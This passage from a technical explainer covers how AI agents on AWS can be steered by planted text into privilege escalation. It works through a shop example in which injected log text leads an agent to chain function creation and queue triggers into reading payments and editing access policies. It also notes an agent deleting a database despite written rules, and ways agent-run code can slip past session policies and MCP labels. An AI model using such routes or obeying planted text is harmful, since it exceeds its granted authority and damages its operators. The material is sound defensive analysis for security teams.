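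To stop people from using an agent to exceed their own rights, Podala Narasimha proposes that the agent present the user's authority together with its own. The systems that carry out its requests would then allow only what both the user and the agent may do. If u is the user and g is the agent, the permitted actions are

A(u) ∩ A(g)

instead of everything in A(g). An employee who cannot read payments could not get an agent to read them on the employee's behalf, even if the agent has the permission.

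Limiting the agent to the rights it shares with the user works less well against planted text. If an administrator with very broad rights asks the agent for help, the agent keeps nearly all of its own rights, and the planted text can influence how it uses them. A message on a queue does not normally carry the user's authority, so a function that reads the message still uses its own role. If an alert or a schedule starts the agent, there is no user whose rights could limit the agent's.

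## How far the paths can be listed in advance

The shop's agent reached a powerful role by creating a function and then connecting it to a queue. Neither action was dangerous alone, so to find such routes in advance, an administrator has to consider sequences of actions as well as individual permissions.

### Counting sequences of actions

An agent with n permitted actions can arrange them in nᵏ ordered sequences of k steps, if it may repeat an action. With forty permitted actions, there are 40³ = 64,000 sequences of three steps. A forty-first action adds

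41³ − 40³ = 68,921 − 64,000 = 4,921

more, although the administrator may have added only one line to a policy. With five steps instead of three, forty actions give about 102 million sequences.

In these figures, each action counts as a single choice, but most actions need a target. If each of the forty actions could apply to any of ten resources, the agent would have 400 choices at every step and 64 million possible three-action sequences.

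Most of these sequences do no harm, and many are impossible, such as deleting a function and then changing its code. The figures therefore measure the size of the search, not the number of attacks. Nobody could review that many sequences by hand, so an analyst needs a way to set aside the harmless ones without looking at each.

### The catalogue of known paths

Security researchers have instead collected combinations of permissions that they know to be dangerous. Datadog Security Labs traces the AWS collection back to Spencer Gietzen, who described 21 privilege escalation paths in 2018. In 2021, Seth Art built a set of deliberately vulnerable practice accounts and raised the number to 31. He found most of the additions by reading the source code of PMapper, a scanner that looks for such paths. Art later joined Datadog and started its catalogue, pathfinding.cloud.

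| Date | Documented paths | Coverage by scanners |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 21 | – |
| September 2021 | 31 | Four tools found between 14 and 22 |
| December 2025 | 65 | Every open-source tool tested missed the same 27 |
| June 2026 | Over a dozen new ones reported | – |

Datadog's last announced total seems to be 65, which Art and Maher (2026) gave in January in *Pathfinding.cloud, Prompt Injection Taxonomy, and spectacular vulnerability disclosure write-ups*. The catalogue accepts contributions from anyone and has probably grown since.

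The June figure comes from Art's (2026) conference talk, *Discovering New AWS Privilege Escalation Paths with an AI-Driven Workflow*. Language models generated possible attacks, some of which were impossible, so automated tests checked whether each one worked. Art does not say how many of the new paths were already among the 65, so adding the two figures could count some paths twice.

Datadog Security Labs' *Pathfinding Labs* (2026) announced a larger number in May, more than 100, but that is the number of practice environments, not paths. Some of the environments demonstrate other kinds of misconfiguration. Others demonstrate routes that have several steps or cross between accounts, which did not fit the catalogue because it records how one principal reaches another in a single step.

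An attacker can combine these single steps. If any of the 65 paths could follow any path, including itself, there would be 65² = 4,225 two-step routes. Far fewer would work in a real account, but a defender who checks only for the catalogued paths could miss all of them.

The growth of the catalogue is also a poor guide to how many paths remain unknown, because new entries include both paths created by new AWS services and old paths that nobody had written down. For example, researchers had known for years about one path in the catalogue that goes through CloudFormation, an infrastructure-as-code service. A close variant, which uses a feature for deploying the same resources to several accounts, was undocumented until Art added it.

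### What the scanners miss

Scanners have struggled to keep up with the list. In the 2021 test described in Bishop Fox's *IAM Vulnerable*, PMapper found 22 of the 31 paths, Pacu 21, Cloudsplaining 19 and AWSPX 14. Only three paths were missed by all four tools. By December 2025, every tool Datadog tested missed the same 27 of 65 paths, or 42%. Datadog may have tested different tools, but it also gives a plausible reason for the wider gap: some projects no longer have active maintainers, and other maintainers have not followed the latest research.

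A more recent comparison shows how much a scanner's score depends on the list of paths. haitmg.pl's *5 AWS IAM Privesc Scanners vs 57 Paths* (2026) ran five tools against 32 paths from Art's practice accounts and 25 from cloud-audit's catalogue. The comparison's author maintains that tool and acknowledges the bias.

| Tool | Art's practice accounts (32 paths) | cloud-audit's own catalogue (25 paths) |
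|---|---|---|
| cloud-audit | 28 | 25 |
| Prowler | 31 | 6 |
| Cloudsplaining | 20 | 0 |
| PMapper | 14 | 5 |
| CloudFox | 1 | 3 |

Prowler found almost every path on the older list and about a quarter of those on the newer one. No single tool found all 57 paths, but cloud-audit, Prowler and PMapper together did. CloudFox's low score is unsurprising because it is mainly a tool for exploring an account. The comparison apparently counted only Prowler's individual checks and left out a separate feature, described in Prowler's *Attack Paths*, that searches a graph for escalation chains.

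Scanners also raise false alarms. In 2021, Pacu and Cloudsplaining did not check which resources a permission covered or whether a suitable role trusted the service, so they could report a path that AWS would block. Bishop Fox still found these reports useful because a later change to the account could open the path. None of the four tools fully evaluated the conditions that policies can attach to a permission, such as the network address a request must come from.

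### How TAC traces permissions

A scanner that works from a list can find only the paths on it. *TAC* (Hu and Khurshid, 2023) instead describes a method that models how permissions spread among users, groups, roles and services, such as servers or functions. A later revision of the paper includes tests that used a language model from 2026.

The researchers manually reviewed the documentation for more than 14,000 AWS operations to check whether each one could help an entity gain permissions. They sorted the ways of gaining permissions into five categories.

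| Category | How an entity gains permissions | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| Permission request | It asks AWS to grant them, for example by attaching a policy to itself | 15 |
| Permission delegation | It gets another service to change an entity's permissions, for example by having CloudFormation change a function's role | 149 |
| Permission inheritance | It joins something that already has them, such as a user group | 6 |
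| Code execution | It runs code on a resource that has them, such as a function | 42 |
| Credential takeover | It creates or resets another entity's credentials | 7 |

Each of the 219 templates is a general rule that gives the type of entity that permissions come from, the type that receives them, and the operations that can connect the two. For instance, one template covers permissions passing from a group to a user through the operation that adds users to groups. Because a template can cover many operations, the number of templates can't be compared directly with Datadog's count of 65 paths.

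TAC applies the templates to a particular account and builds a permission flow graph, which has four parts:

- E is the set of entities.
- F is the set of possible flows. A flow from e₁ to e₂ means that e₂ can receive e₁'s permissions.
- A(e) is the set of relevant permissions that entity e holds. TAC leaves out any permission that is neither the attacker's target nor able to switch on a flow.
- W records whether each flow is currently on or off.

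TAC then passes permissions along every flow that is on. In each round, entity e₂ keeps what it has and adds what its sources have:

A′(e₂) = A(e₂) ∪ ⋃ A(e₁), for all flows (e₁, e₂) in F that are on

TAC repeats the round until no entity gains new permissions. At this fixed point, the graph shows the permissions every entity effectively holds. The earlier estimate of a principal's reach added only the permissions of roles one step away, whereas this calculation follows chains of any length.

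TAC next supposes that an attacker controls one entity, u, and wants a target permission, l, that u does not hold. If u has a permission that can switch on another flow, TAC switches it on and calculates the fixed point again. An escalation path exists if there is a sequence of permissions p₁, …, pₙ, each available to u when it is needed, such that

G₀ → G₁ → … → Gₙ, with l in Aₙ(u)

where Gᵢ is the graph after u has used pᵢ.

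Hu and Khurshid illustrate the method with a simplified version of the 2019 breach at the bank Capital One. The attacker controls a server whose role allows it to take on a second role, which can read stored files. In the first fixed point, the server can take on the second role but cannot read the files. When it takes on that role, a flow from the role to the server becomes active. In the next fixed point, the server can read the files, so TAC reports a path.

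This method avoids going through sequences one at a time because, in the model, the attacker never loses a permission by gaining or using another, so the attacker can use all available permissions in any order. Each round except the last must give at least one entity a new permission, so the calculation eventually stops. The accounts in the main benchmark have 137 entities and 1,282 permissions on average, which allows at most 137 × 1,282 = 175,634 such gains. By comparison, there are about 2.1 billion possible three-step sequences of 1,282 permissions.

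### How well TAC works

The only public benchmark was the set of 31 paths in Art's practice accounts, each with two or three entities. Hu and Khurshid therefore used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini to generate 2,500 larger accounts. For each one, the model generated a fictional organisation, added a misconfiguration based on documented attacks, and described step by step how an attacker could reach the target. Hu and Khurshid checked every explanation by hand. They set aside 500 of these accounts for testing and added the 31 public ones and two real company configurations from a cloud security startup.

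| Detector | Missed, 500 generated accounts | Missed, 31 public accounts | Missed, 2 company accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAC | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| PMapper | 12% | 29% | 2 |
| Pacu | 20% | 32% | 2 |
| Cloudsplaining | 26% | 39% | 2 |

Most analyses took less than a second. The larger company account, with 251 entities and 2,826 permissions, took less than 40 seconds.

The results are strong evidence that TAC finds known kinds of path and follows long chains. Both company accounts contained a chain of at least five steps, but two accounts are too few to estimate a rate. The zero miss rate is weaker evidence about unknown paths, because the generated accounts and the templates draw on much of the same documentation. A path that AWS's documentation does not reveal would probably be missing from both. The tests used only 206 of the 219 templates.

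The researchers say that TAC and the three other tools never raise false alarms, so they measured only missed paths. That claim is hard to reconcile with Bishop Fox's findings about Pacu and Cloudsplaining. Every test account contained a real path, so the benchmark could not measure how often a detector flags a safe account.

The paper may also understate what PMapper covers. It lists PMapper as missing code execution and credential takeover entirely, but Bishop Fox found that PMapper detected changes to a function's code and the creation of access keys. The April 2026 test by haitmg.pl recorded PMapper as missing both. The software versions and test setups differ, so a company has good reason to try a scanner on its own accounts before relying on published scores.

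Hu and Khurshid also tested a version of TAC for customers who do not want to show an outside auditor their whole account. The customer reveals some of the entities. TAC asks whether particular entities hold particular permissions, and the customer can refuse to answer. On the generated accounts, this version missed 57% of paths with ten questions and 27% with a hundred. It found both company paths within 60 questions. So a method that reliably finds paths in a complete account can miss many when it has only part of one.

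### Solving the shop's account

In the shop, the agent is the entity an attacker may control. The other entities are the three roles, the website functions with the role app-web, and the nightly function with the role app-billing.

The graph also needs the functions that the agent might create. The agent could create any number of them, but a function's permissions depend on its role, not its code, so one placeholder for each of the three roles can represent them all. These placeholders would not be enough for measuring the attack surface, which also depends on the code.

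TAC's description has an attacker use one permission at a time to switch on flows. In the shop, some flows also depend on whether anything runs the function, so the rules need an extra condition:

- Permission (a), reading the logs, switches on no flow.
- Permission (b) switches on a flow from any of the three roles to a new function.
- Permission (c) switches on a flow from a new function to the agent if the function's role can read the orders queue.
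- Permission (d) switches on a flow from an existing function to the agent if something already runs that function.
- Permission to edit access policies can give the agent anything that the account's policies can grant.

At the start, the website functions receive app-web's right to read the product list, and the nightly function receives app-billing's right to read payments. Another round adds nothing, so this is the first fixed point. The agent still has only its four permissions, which it can now use.

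| Permission used | Flow switched on | What comes within the agent's reach |
|---|---|---|
| (d) | Website functions → agent | Reading the product list |
| (d) | Nightly function → agent | Reading payments, once the schedule runs the new code |
| (b) | app-migrate → new function | Nothing yet |
| (c) | New function → agent | Reading the orders queue and editing access policies |
| Editing access policies | All grantable permissions → agent | Everything that the account's policies can grant |

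The agent's four permissions form 4² = 16 ordered pairs. Only one of them, (b) followed by (c), leads to editing access policies. New functions with the app-web or app-billing role do not help at first, because neither role can read the queue.

Now suppose the shop takes away permission (c) and runs the calculation again. The agent can still create a function with app-migrate, but nothing starts it, so editing access policies is out of reach. The agent can still get at payments because the nightly function already has a schedule. Repeating the calculation for each permission gives these results:

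| Permission removed | Can the agent reach payments? | Can it reach policy editing? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes |
| (a) | Yes | Yes |
| (b) | Yes | No |
| (c) | Yes | No |
| (d) | Yes | Yes |

The shop cannot protect the payments by removing only one permission. Without (d), the agent cannot change the nightly function, but it can still edit the access policies to let itself read payments. To block both paths, the shop would have to remove (d) and either (b) or (c). Instead of removing (b) or (c), it could delete app-migrate, which nobody uses, but the agent would then need another role for functions that read the queue.

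TAC would discard permission (a) as irrelevant because reading logs does not grant other permissions. But the visitor's text reaches the agent through the logs, so removing (a) would block this attack. It would not change what the agent could do after a mistake or another successful injection. The graph shows the worst that could happen if somebody controlled the agent, but not how likely that is.

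### The Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman theorem

We can answer this question for the shop's account because the account is small, but no method can answer the same kind of question for every system. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved this in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), using a simple model of access rights.

A protection system in their model consists of a finite set of rights and a finite set of commands. Its current state, or configuration, includes subjects, which can hold rights, and objects, which those rights apply to. Every subject is also an object. A table called the access matrix has a row for each subject and a column for each object, and each cell lists the subject's rights to the object.

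A command can check whether certain rights are present and then carry out a fixed list of operations. The six kinds of operation are entering or deleting a right, creating or destroying a subject, and creating or destroying an object. A command leaks a right if it enters the right into a cell that did not already contain it. A configuration is safe for a right if no sequence of commands starting from it can leak that right.

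Harrison and colleagues proved that safety is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every protection system, configuration and right, whether the configuration is safe for that right. They also showed that there is a single protection system for which no algorithm can answer this question for every configuration and right.

Some leaks are intentional, such as when an owner shares a file. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest removing trusted subjects from the matrix before asking whether a right can reach anyone else.

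### Why creating new subjects matters

The proof simulates a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape of unlimited length, in the access matrix. Each subject represents one square of the tape, and a right the subject holds over itself represents the symbol on that square. Ownership rights link the squares in order, and another right marks the machine's position and current state. A command simulates each move by changing a few rights.

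When the Turing machine reaches the end of the tape used so far, a command creates another subject. A chosen right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can decide for every Turing machine whether that will happen, so none can decide in every case whether the right will leak.

The ability to create subjects gives the imitation an unlimited tape. Without any creation, the number of possible matrices is finite. For example, ten subjects with no other objects have 100 cells. With four rights, each present or absent in every cell, there are

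2⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 2.6 × 10¹²⁰

possible matrices. An algorithm could in principle search them all, so the question is decidable, but it can still take far too long. Harrison and colleagues proved that this case is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory (in technical terms, it is complete in polynomial space). A limit on how many resources an account may contain has a similar effect, since it makes the question decidable without making it easy.

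Harrison and colleagues also found an algorithm for systems in which every command performs only one operation. Such a command cannot both create a subject and give it rights, so all new subjects start out alike and an attacker gains nothing by creating many of them. This case is NP-complete when the system is part of the input, so a path is easy to check once found but probably hard to find in general.

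Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, point out that the original proof for this case wrongly ignored commands that delete rights or destroy subjects. Deleting a right and entering it again counts as a leak under the 1976 definition, so deletions can affect the answer. They supplied a corrected proof with the same conclusion. They also corrected an argument about leaks involving one particular object, and the general theorem still holds.

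AWS does not fit the one-operation case, because a single request can create a function and attach a role to it. Some AWS accounts can still be analysed. The shop's agent, for example, can create any number of functions, but the three placeholders cover everything that their roles allow. Creation is harder to handle when each new entity can have different rights or change what later entities can do. If an agent can already edit every access policy, an analyst has little need to explore what it might create next.

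The choice of model also affects how hard the search is. *CloudLens* (Kazdagli, Tiwari and Kumar, 2024) treats an attack as a planning problem, in which a program looks for the shortest sequence of actions that reaches a harmful result. Kazdagli, Tiwari and Kumar say that finding attack paths in this model is NP-hard, so no fast method is likely to work in every case. Hu and Khurshid say that TAC's calculation takes polynomial time, so it remains manageable as accounts grow. In CloudLens, an identity can take on only one role in a plan, whereas in TAC it can accumulate permissions from several.

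### Analysing one moment

A defender can answer the theorem by saying that nobody needs a method that works for every possible system. AWS publishes most of its rules, and an account contains a finite number of policies and resources at any moment. A program can copy this state and search it for paths. Harrison and colleagues write that their result does not rule out proving a particular system safe.

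SpecterOps' *AWSHound* (2026) describes a free tool that works this way. The tool reads the settings of one or more AWS accounts and builds a graph for BloodHound, a program that finds attack paths. It tries to determine whether a principal can perform an action on a resource in the circumstances of a particular request. AWS's own simulator checks this for one action and one principal at a time, so an analyst would need many calls to find a chain that crosses several accounts.

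AWSHound works out most of the paths in advance. It combines the policies that grant permissions with those that limit them, applying different rules to different services. Its graph has 156 kinds of connection, but it follows only 36 when searching for a path. For example, a role may name a user as trusted, but the user may still lack permission to take on the role. AWSHound records the trust, but adds a usable connection only when the role's policy and the user's policy both allow it.

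Some conditions can be checked only when somebody sends a request, such as the network address it comes from or whether the user has just confirmed a login code. AWSHound treats these conditions as unknown. It generally keeps a permission it cannot rule out and ignores a denial it cannot confirm. It can therefore list paths that would fail in practice, but it misses fewer real paths than it would if it treated every unknown condition as blocking an attacker.

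A snapshot also contains only what the tool collects. AWSHound does not analyse network rules, read function code or collect the contents of environment variables, which are settings that programs read when they run. The published list of what it collects about functions also omits queue connections. In the shop, AWSHound could show that the agent can pass app-migrate to a function but might not show how the agent can get that function to run.

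### What a snapshot cannot show

AWS keeps adding services, and each one may offer another way to run code with a role. TAC's users can add a template for a new operation without changing the search method, but someone must first read the documentation and recognise the risk. Until then, an agent may have a permission whose consequences are missing from the graph. If an agent's policy allows every action in a service, including future ones, the agent can gain such a permission without anyone editing the policy.

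Documentation may also leave out some of what a service does. Hu and Khurshid based their templates on documented operations, but the attack on AWS's build service depended on extracting a token from memory, and the flaw in AgentCore's package helper depended on how a library handled a package name. An administrator could not have found either by reading the permissions in a policy. Testing attacks in real accounts, as Art does, can catch some differences between documentation and behaviour, but it covers only attacks that a person or a model has proposed.

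The account also changes after the snapshot. Suppose the shop removes the role app-migrate, and a scan finds no route to editing access policies. A month later, an employee gives app-billing the right to read the orders queue. The agent can now create a function with app-billing, connect it to the queue and use it to read payments, even if the shop has also removed permission (d). The agent's own policy has not changed. A company can repeat the scan after every change, but an agent that creates resources can make the latest scan out of date within seconds.

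Some rights come from outside the cloud account. A token for a code repository or another provider may let an agent change a program that later runs in AWS. A graph of AWS permissions would not include the token's rights unless somebody added the other service. Datadog Security Labs notes that even permission to list functions often reveals credentials stored in the functions' settings. When the catalogue launched, Art had not yet decided whether to include paths that depend on finding credentials, because a given resource may not contain any.

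An agent can also do harm without gaining new permissions. In the PocketOS case, the token already allowed the deletion, so a search for new permissions starting from the token would have found nothing. CloudLens partly addresses this by also searching for actions such as deleting data, copying it to a public place or encrypting it for ransom. Kazdagli and colleagues tested it on 14 real AWS configurations and report that it found a broader range of attacks than existing tools such as PMapper. An analyst still has to specify which results count as harmful.

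## Permission limits set outside the agent's reach

An administrator can forbid a harmful result even without being able to list every path to it. For example, the shop might bar everyone except its administrator from editing access policies by any route.

AWS checks every request separately, so dangerous combinations are easy to miss, but a ban on a single action is effective. Suppose a rule denies action x to every principal in the account. An attack may take many steps and pass through functions and queues, but every step that changes the account is a request, and AWS applies the rule to each one. No sequence can then include x, so the administrator does not have to search the sequences for it. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman's theorem does not rule this out, because a right cannot leak if no command can enter it into the access matrix.

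This reasoning holds only if the rule covers every principal that could send the request and every action that has the forbidden effect. The agent must also be unable to change the rule.

An instruction in the agent's prompt does not meet these conditions. PocketOS had given its agent written rules against destructive actions, and the agent deleted the database anyway. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* (2026) recommends fixed controls outside the agent's reasoning, because planted text can override a developer's instructions to a model. Podala Narasimha requires every control to hold even if an attacker has taken over the agent completely. AWS says specialised agents may eventually replace some of the fixed controls, but planted text might then mislead those agents too.

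### One identity per agent

Agents often use a developer's own broad role. In an April 2026 guide to agent access, AWS recommends giving them narrower roles made for agents. The company can then restrict the agent without restricting the developer, and can tell their actions apart in its logs. AWS also suggests labelling these roles so that a security team can list them and find any that lack a permission ceiling.

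Podala Narasimha goes further by giving each agent and each class of tool server its own identity. The isolated environments that run agent-written code get no credentials.

Agents should also use temporary credentials that work only with the service they are meant for. The key stolen from METR worked for three weeks, whereas the temporary credentials in AWS's examples expire after an hour. An hour is still long enough for a fast attacker, since the intruder in the Sysdig case got an administrator's keys in eight minutes.

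### Session policies

A program that requests temporary credentials for a role can attach a session policy, which narrows the role's permissions for that session only. AWS recommends doing this for each tool call. A log search, for example, would then run with credentials that can only read logs, even if the agent's role also allows creating functions.

A session policy reliably limits an agent only if the agent cannot request the credentials itself. On AgentCore, the agent's main role cannot be narrowed for individual calls, so AWS has the agent's program use that role to request credentials for a second role, narrowed by a session policy. If planted text gets the agent to run code on the same machine, that code could use the main role to request the second role's credentials without a session policy. Session policies limit mistakes well, but an attacker who can run code may get around them.

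Companies that use a ready-made coding assistant usually cannot add session policies, because they do not control its code. They have to choose a narrow role before the agent starts and cap that role's permissions.

### Permission boundaries

In AWS, a permissions boundary sets the maximum permissions a single user or role can have but doesn't grant any. AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* gives the example of a user named Shirley, whose boundary allows actions on storage, monitoring and servers. Her only policy allows her to create users. Shirley can't do anything, because no action appears in both the boundary and the policy.

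A boundary can block an attack path that the policy alone appears to allow. In an example from SpecterOps, a deployment role's policy allows it to create functions, change their code and pass them any role. Its boundary allows the first two actions but omits passing roles. That omission is enough, without an explicit denial, to prevent the deployment role from giving a new function a more privileged role.

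The same boundary leaves another path open, because the deployment role can still change the code of existing functions that have strong roles.

### Limits on a whole organisation

AWS customers can group their accounts into an organisation and use a service control policy (SCP) to cap the permissions available in all of them. According to AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)*, an SCP applies to every user and role in the accounts it covers, including the root user, the account owner's login that otherwise has full access. An administrator in one of these accounts cannot override the SCP by granting more permissions.

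SCPs have several exceptions:

- They do not apply to the management account, from which the customer runs the organisation.
- They do not limit service-linked roles, which AWS services use to do their own work in a customer's account.
- They do not limit principals from accounts outside the organisation, even when those principals use a resource inside it.
- They cannot restrict a short list of tasks, such as signing up for a support plan as the root user.

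The exception for outside principals matters if an agent opens a storage bucket to outsiders. An SCP limits only the customer's own principals, so it does not block a request from an outsider's account. A resource control policy (RCP) applies to the customer's resources, whoever sends the request. The customer could use an RCP to deny outsiders access to its buckets even if an agent changes a bucket's settings.

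Someone who controls the management account can remove these limits. Turning off SCPs for an organisation detaches all of them, and turning them on again does not reattach them. An operations agent should therefore have no access to the management account.

### The rule for effective permissions

The different policies combine as sets of requests. For a given principal, let

- I be what its own policies allow,
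- B be what its permission boundary allows,
- S be what its session policy allows,
- O be what the organisation's SCPs and RCPs allow, and
- D be what any applicable policy explicitly denies.

If the principal has no boundary or session policy, B or S includes every request. In the simplest case, the principal may send the requests in

(I ∩ B ∩ S ∩ O) \ D

The backslash means "except".

Some resources have policies of their own that name who may use them, and these complicate the rule. AWS (2025) explains how such a policy works when the principal and the resource are in the same account:

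| Whom the resource's policy names | Limits that still apply |
|---|---|
| A role | Boundary, session policy, organisation's limits and explicit denials |
| A user, or one particular session of a role | Organisation's limits and explicit denials |

If R is the set of requests that resource policies grant directly to a user or session, the rule becomes

(((I ∩ B ∩ S) ∪ R) ∩ O) \ D

There is also an exception for roles. If the resource's policy admits everyone and then uses a condition to narrow access to one role, the role's boundary and session policy do not limit the grant. Two policies that look equivalent can therefore give different results. The permissions required also vary by service. Taking on a role requires permission from both the caller's policy and the role's own policy, but SpecterOps notes that either the caller's policy or the bucket's policy is enough to read a bucket in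 the same account.

In an AWS example, an employee called Nikhil has a permissions boundary that explicitly denies access to a bucket of logs but does not mention the service that stores the company's secrets. The denial keeps him out of the bucket even if somebody edits the bucket's policy to let him in, but he can read a secret if somebody edits that secret's policy to allow it. A company that wants to rule out an action should therefore deny it explicitly rather than just leave it out of the boundary.

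### Ceilings and passed roles

A boundary on the agent's role limits only requests the agent sends with that role. When the agent passes another role to a function, the function's requests come from a different principal, so the boundary does not apply to them.

In AWS's example, the company's administrator, María, lets another employee, Zhang, create users. Zhang's own permissions boundary does not allow any storage actions, but the boundary that María requires for new users does. Zhang can therefore create a user, such as Nikhil, who can read storage that Zhang cannot. AWS comments that María "effectively trusts Zhang with access to Amazon S3", its file storage service.

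The earlier notation makes the difference clear. If agent p has a boundary B and can pass role r to a function that will run, the actions within its reach are

(A(p) ∩ B) ∪ A(r)

With an account-wide denial D instead of the boundary, they are

(A(p) ∪ A(r)) \ D

The boundary can remove p's permission to pass r, which excludes A(r). If p can still pass r, the boundary does not reduce what r allows. The denial applies to both.

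| Limit | Requests from the agent | Requests from a function with a passed role | Requests from another organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session policy on the agent | Limited | Not limited | Not limited |
| Boundary on the agent's role | Limited | Not limited | Not limited |
| Boundary on the passed role | Not limited | Limited | Not limited |
| SCP on the account | Limited | Limited | Not limited |
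| RCP on the account's resources | Limited | Limited | Limited |

The table leaves out the exceptions above. RCPs also cover only the services that support them. If an agent assumes a role in another account, its own account's SCPs no longer apply, because its requests then come from the other account.

### Three limits for the shop

The shop has a single account. If it creates an organisation from this account, the account becomes the management account, which SCPs do not apply to. The shop therefore has to create a separate account to manage the organisation and add its existing account as a member. It can then set three limits.

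The shop limits which roles the agent can pass by replacing the "app-" pattern with the name of one new role, app-queue, which can read the orders queue and write logs. The agent can still create a function that works on the queue, but the function can no longer edit access policies.

**A boundary on new roles.** The shop blocks the creation of any role without a specific permissions boundary, which explicitly denies reading payments and editing access policies. María uses the same method for new users, so when Zhang forgets to set the boundary on Nikhil's account, AWS refuses to create the user. The shop also has to prevent people and agents from removing or editing the boundary.

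This limit has no effect at first, because the agent cannot create roles, but it will matter if an employee later lets the agent create one. Another account may already trust the new role. SpecterOps' *Attack Path Management Comes to AWS* (2026) explains that a policy that trusts a whole account can cover identities created after the policy.

The shop uses a service control policy (SCP) to stop everyone except the administrator's role from editing access policies. If a function with app-migrate tries to edit one, AWS now blocks the edit.

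Applying the permission flow graph again gives these results:

| Limits in place | Can the agent reach payments? | Can it reach policy editing? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes |
| Only app-queue can be passed | Yes | No |
| Boundary on new roles | Yes | Yes |
| Denial of policy edits | Yes | No |
| All three | Yes | No |
| All three, and no code changes to the nightly function | No | No |

The agent can still reach the payments because it can change the nightly function's code. An account-wide denial cannot easily prevent this. The shop could deny payments to every role except app-billing, but the changed code would run with that role. AWS checks which role sends a request, not who wrote the code that sends it. The shop therefore has to narrow permission (d) so that it no longer covers the nightly function.

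The restriction on passing roles overlaps with the denial of policy edits, but keeping both is useful because an employee might later let app-billing read the orders queue. The agent would gain nothing from that change, since the only role it can pass is app-queue.

Even with all these limits, planted text could lead the agent to break the website's functions or change them to copy what visitors enter. A new function could still take orders from the queue and send them to an outside address.

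### Which actions a denial has to name

To deny policy edits, the shop has to list the actions that edit policies, and it could miss one. AWS has the same problem when it writes such rules for customers. In a new version of its service, so far open only to some customers, AWS manages an SCP itself. According to AWS's *Managed policies for your organization*, this SCP denies twelve actions on a protected group of roles to everyone except one AWS role. It also stops the account from leaving the organisation, because the SCP would no longer apply to the account if it left.

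Copying these twelve actions would not fully protect the shop's own roles. Several roles can share one policy document, and editing it changes the permissions of all of them without a request about any role. María's rules for Zhang deny edits to the documents that set the boundaries, but the shop would have to protect every policy document its roles use. It would also need entries for buckets, queues and other resources that have their own policies.

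This list is much shorter than a list of attack paths because it contains only the ways of doing one forbidden thing. But AWS can add to those ways when it launches a service. AWS's *Strategies for using SCPs* says that deny lists need less maintenance because customers do not have to update them for new services. But without an update, an agent can use any new service that its own policy allows.

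Unlike a list of denied actions, a list of allowed actions blocks a new service until somebody approves it. AWS's managed SCP combines the two. It denies nearly everything outside a few regions, apart from listed exceptions, so it blocks new services outside those regions by default. For an agent's own policy, a list of allowed actions is usually safer, since the agent rarely needs a service nobody has considered yet.

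The exception for the administrator's role is another possible gap. If somebody gives that role to a function whose code the agent can change, the denial will not apply to the function.

### Proving what a policy allows

An administrator can test a policy with sample requests, but cannot try every combination of principal, action, resource and condition. AWS's Zelkova tool instead translates policies into logical formulas and uses solvers to analyze all possible requests at once. AWS customers can use Zelkova through IAM Access Analyzer, which can check, for example, whether a new version of a policy allows anything the old version did not.

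Let P(q) mean that a policy allows request q, and let G(q) mean that q is acceptable to the administrator. The policy is safe in this sense if

P(q) implies G(q), for every request q

The solver searches for a request q that breaks the rule, meaning that P(q) is true and G(q) is false. If it proves that none exists, the statement holds for every request, including those nobody thought to test. If it finds one, the policy allows a request it should not.

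If the shop had asked whether permission (b) let the agent pass only app-web and app-billing, the solver would have returned no. The result would have been the same even if app-migrate had not existed yet, because the solver checks every name that fits the pattern.

A proof says nothing beyond the statement it proves. In the original account, the shop could have proved that the agent's policy never allows it to edit access policies. This would have been true, but the agent could still have had a function do so in two steps. A proof about the agent's policy alone also leaves out

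- the permissions of the roles that the agent can pass or use through existing functions,
- whether a function has a trigger,
- what a function's code does, and
- tokens for services outside AWS.

A proof about the account-wide denial is more useful, because showing that the SCP never allows anyone but the administrator to send a certain request covers every step of every path, apart from the exceptions to SCPs. The administrator still has to choose the right statement to prove. AWS also lets teams write rules for agents' tool calls in a language called Cedar, or describe the rules in ordinary words for a model to translate. AWS tells teams to review the translation. This matters because software can enforce a mistranslated rule exactly as written.

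### Acting within a user's rights

Under delegated authority, an agent g acting for a user u can use only the rights they both have, A(u) ∩ A(g). The systems that receive the agent's requests need a way to check both the user's rights and the agent's.

Podala Narasimha proposes using token exchange, a standard method. The user signs in and gets a token. A gateway between the agent and its tools exchanges this for a token that has fewer rights and names both the user and the agent, so the tools can check the rights of both.

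On Kubernetes, the agent can instead send requests in the user's name, under a rule that limits which users it may impersonate. The log records both identities, but Kubernetes checks only the user's permissions, not whether the agent has them too. An agent impersonating an administrator has the administrator's rights for that request, so the rule should exclude anyone with very broad access.

Users can authorise an agent to use AWS's MCP server on their behalf. AWS specifies that this gives the agent no additional permissions. The agent therefore cannot exceed the user's permissions, but it may still have far more than the task needs.

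### Telling agent calls from human ones

When an agent works with a developer's credentials, a denial on the developer's role restricts both. In March 2026, AWS described two labels that distinguish the agent's requests from the developer's. One marks any request that comes through an MCP server run by AWS, and the other names the server. AWS adds the labels itself, so the agent cannot forge or remove them. A company can use them to let a developer delete files by hand while blocking the developer's agent from doing so.

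Restricting the agent's tools would not achieve this. A single tool on AWS's main MCP server can call more than 15,000 AWS operations.

The denial applies only to labelled requests, and AWS acknowledges that an agent with a command line can send unlabelled ones directly to AWS, using the same credentials for the same operation. MCP servers that customers run themselves do not add the labels unless customers program them to, and customers then have to trust that nobody has altered the program. Pico, in *AWS marked the agent traffic*, says the label also disappears when an agent calls a function that acts with its own role, though Pico sells a competing product and neither AWS guide discusses this case.

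These rules are also easy to get wrong. An example in AWS's March guide limits Kubernetes operations to one MCP server by denying requests whose label does not name that server. AWS treats a missing label as a mismatch, so the rule would apparently also have blocked developers working without an agent. The version in the April guide applies the denial only to requests from MCP servers.

A rule can also stop working without anyone editing it. When AWS first released its MCP server, customers could deny an agent permission to use it. AWS no longer checks that permission and now warns that the old denials have no effect. Customers who have not rewritten them may wrongly believe that agents are blocked. Companies should regularly test their most important limits by sending a request that AWS ought to refuse.

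### Government guidance

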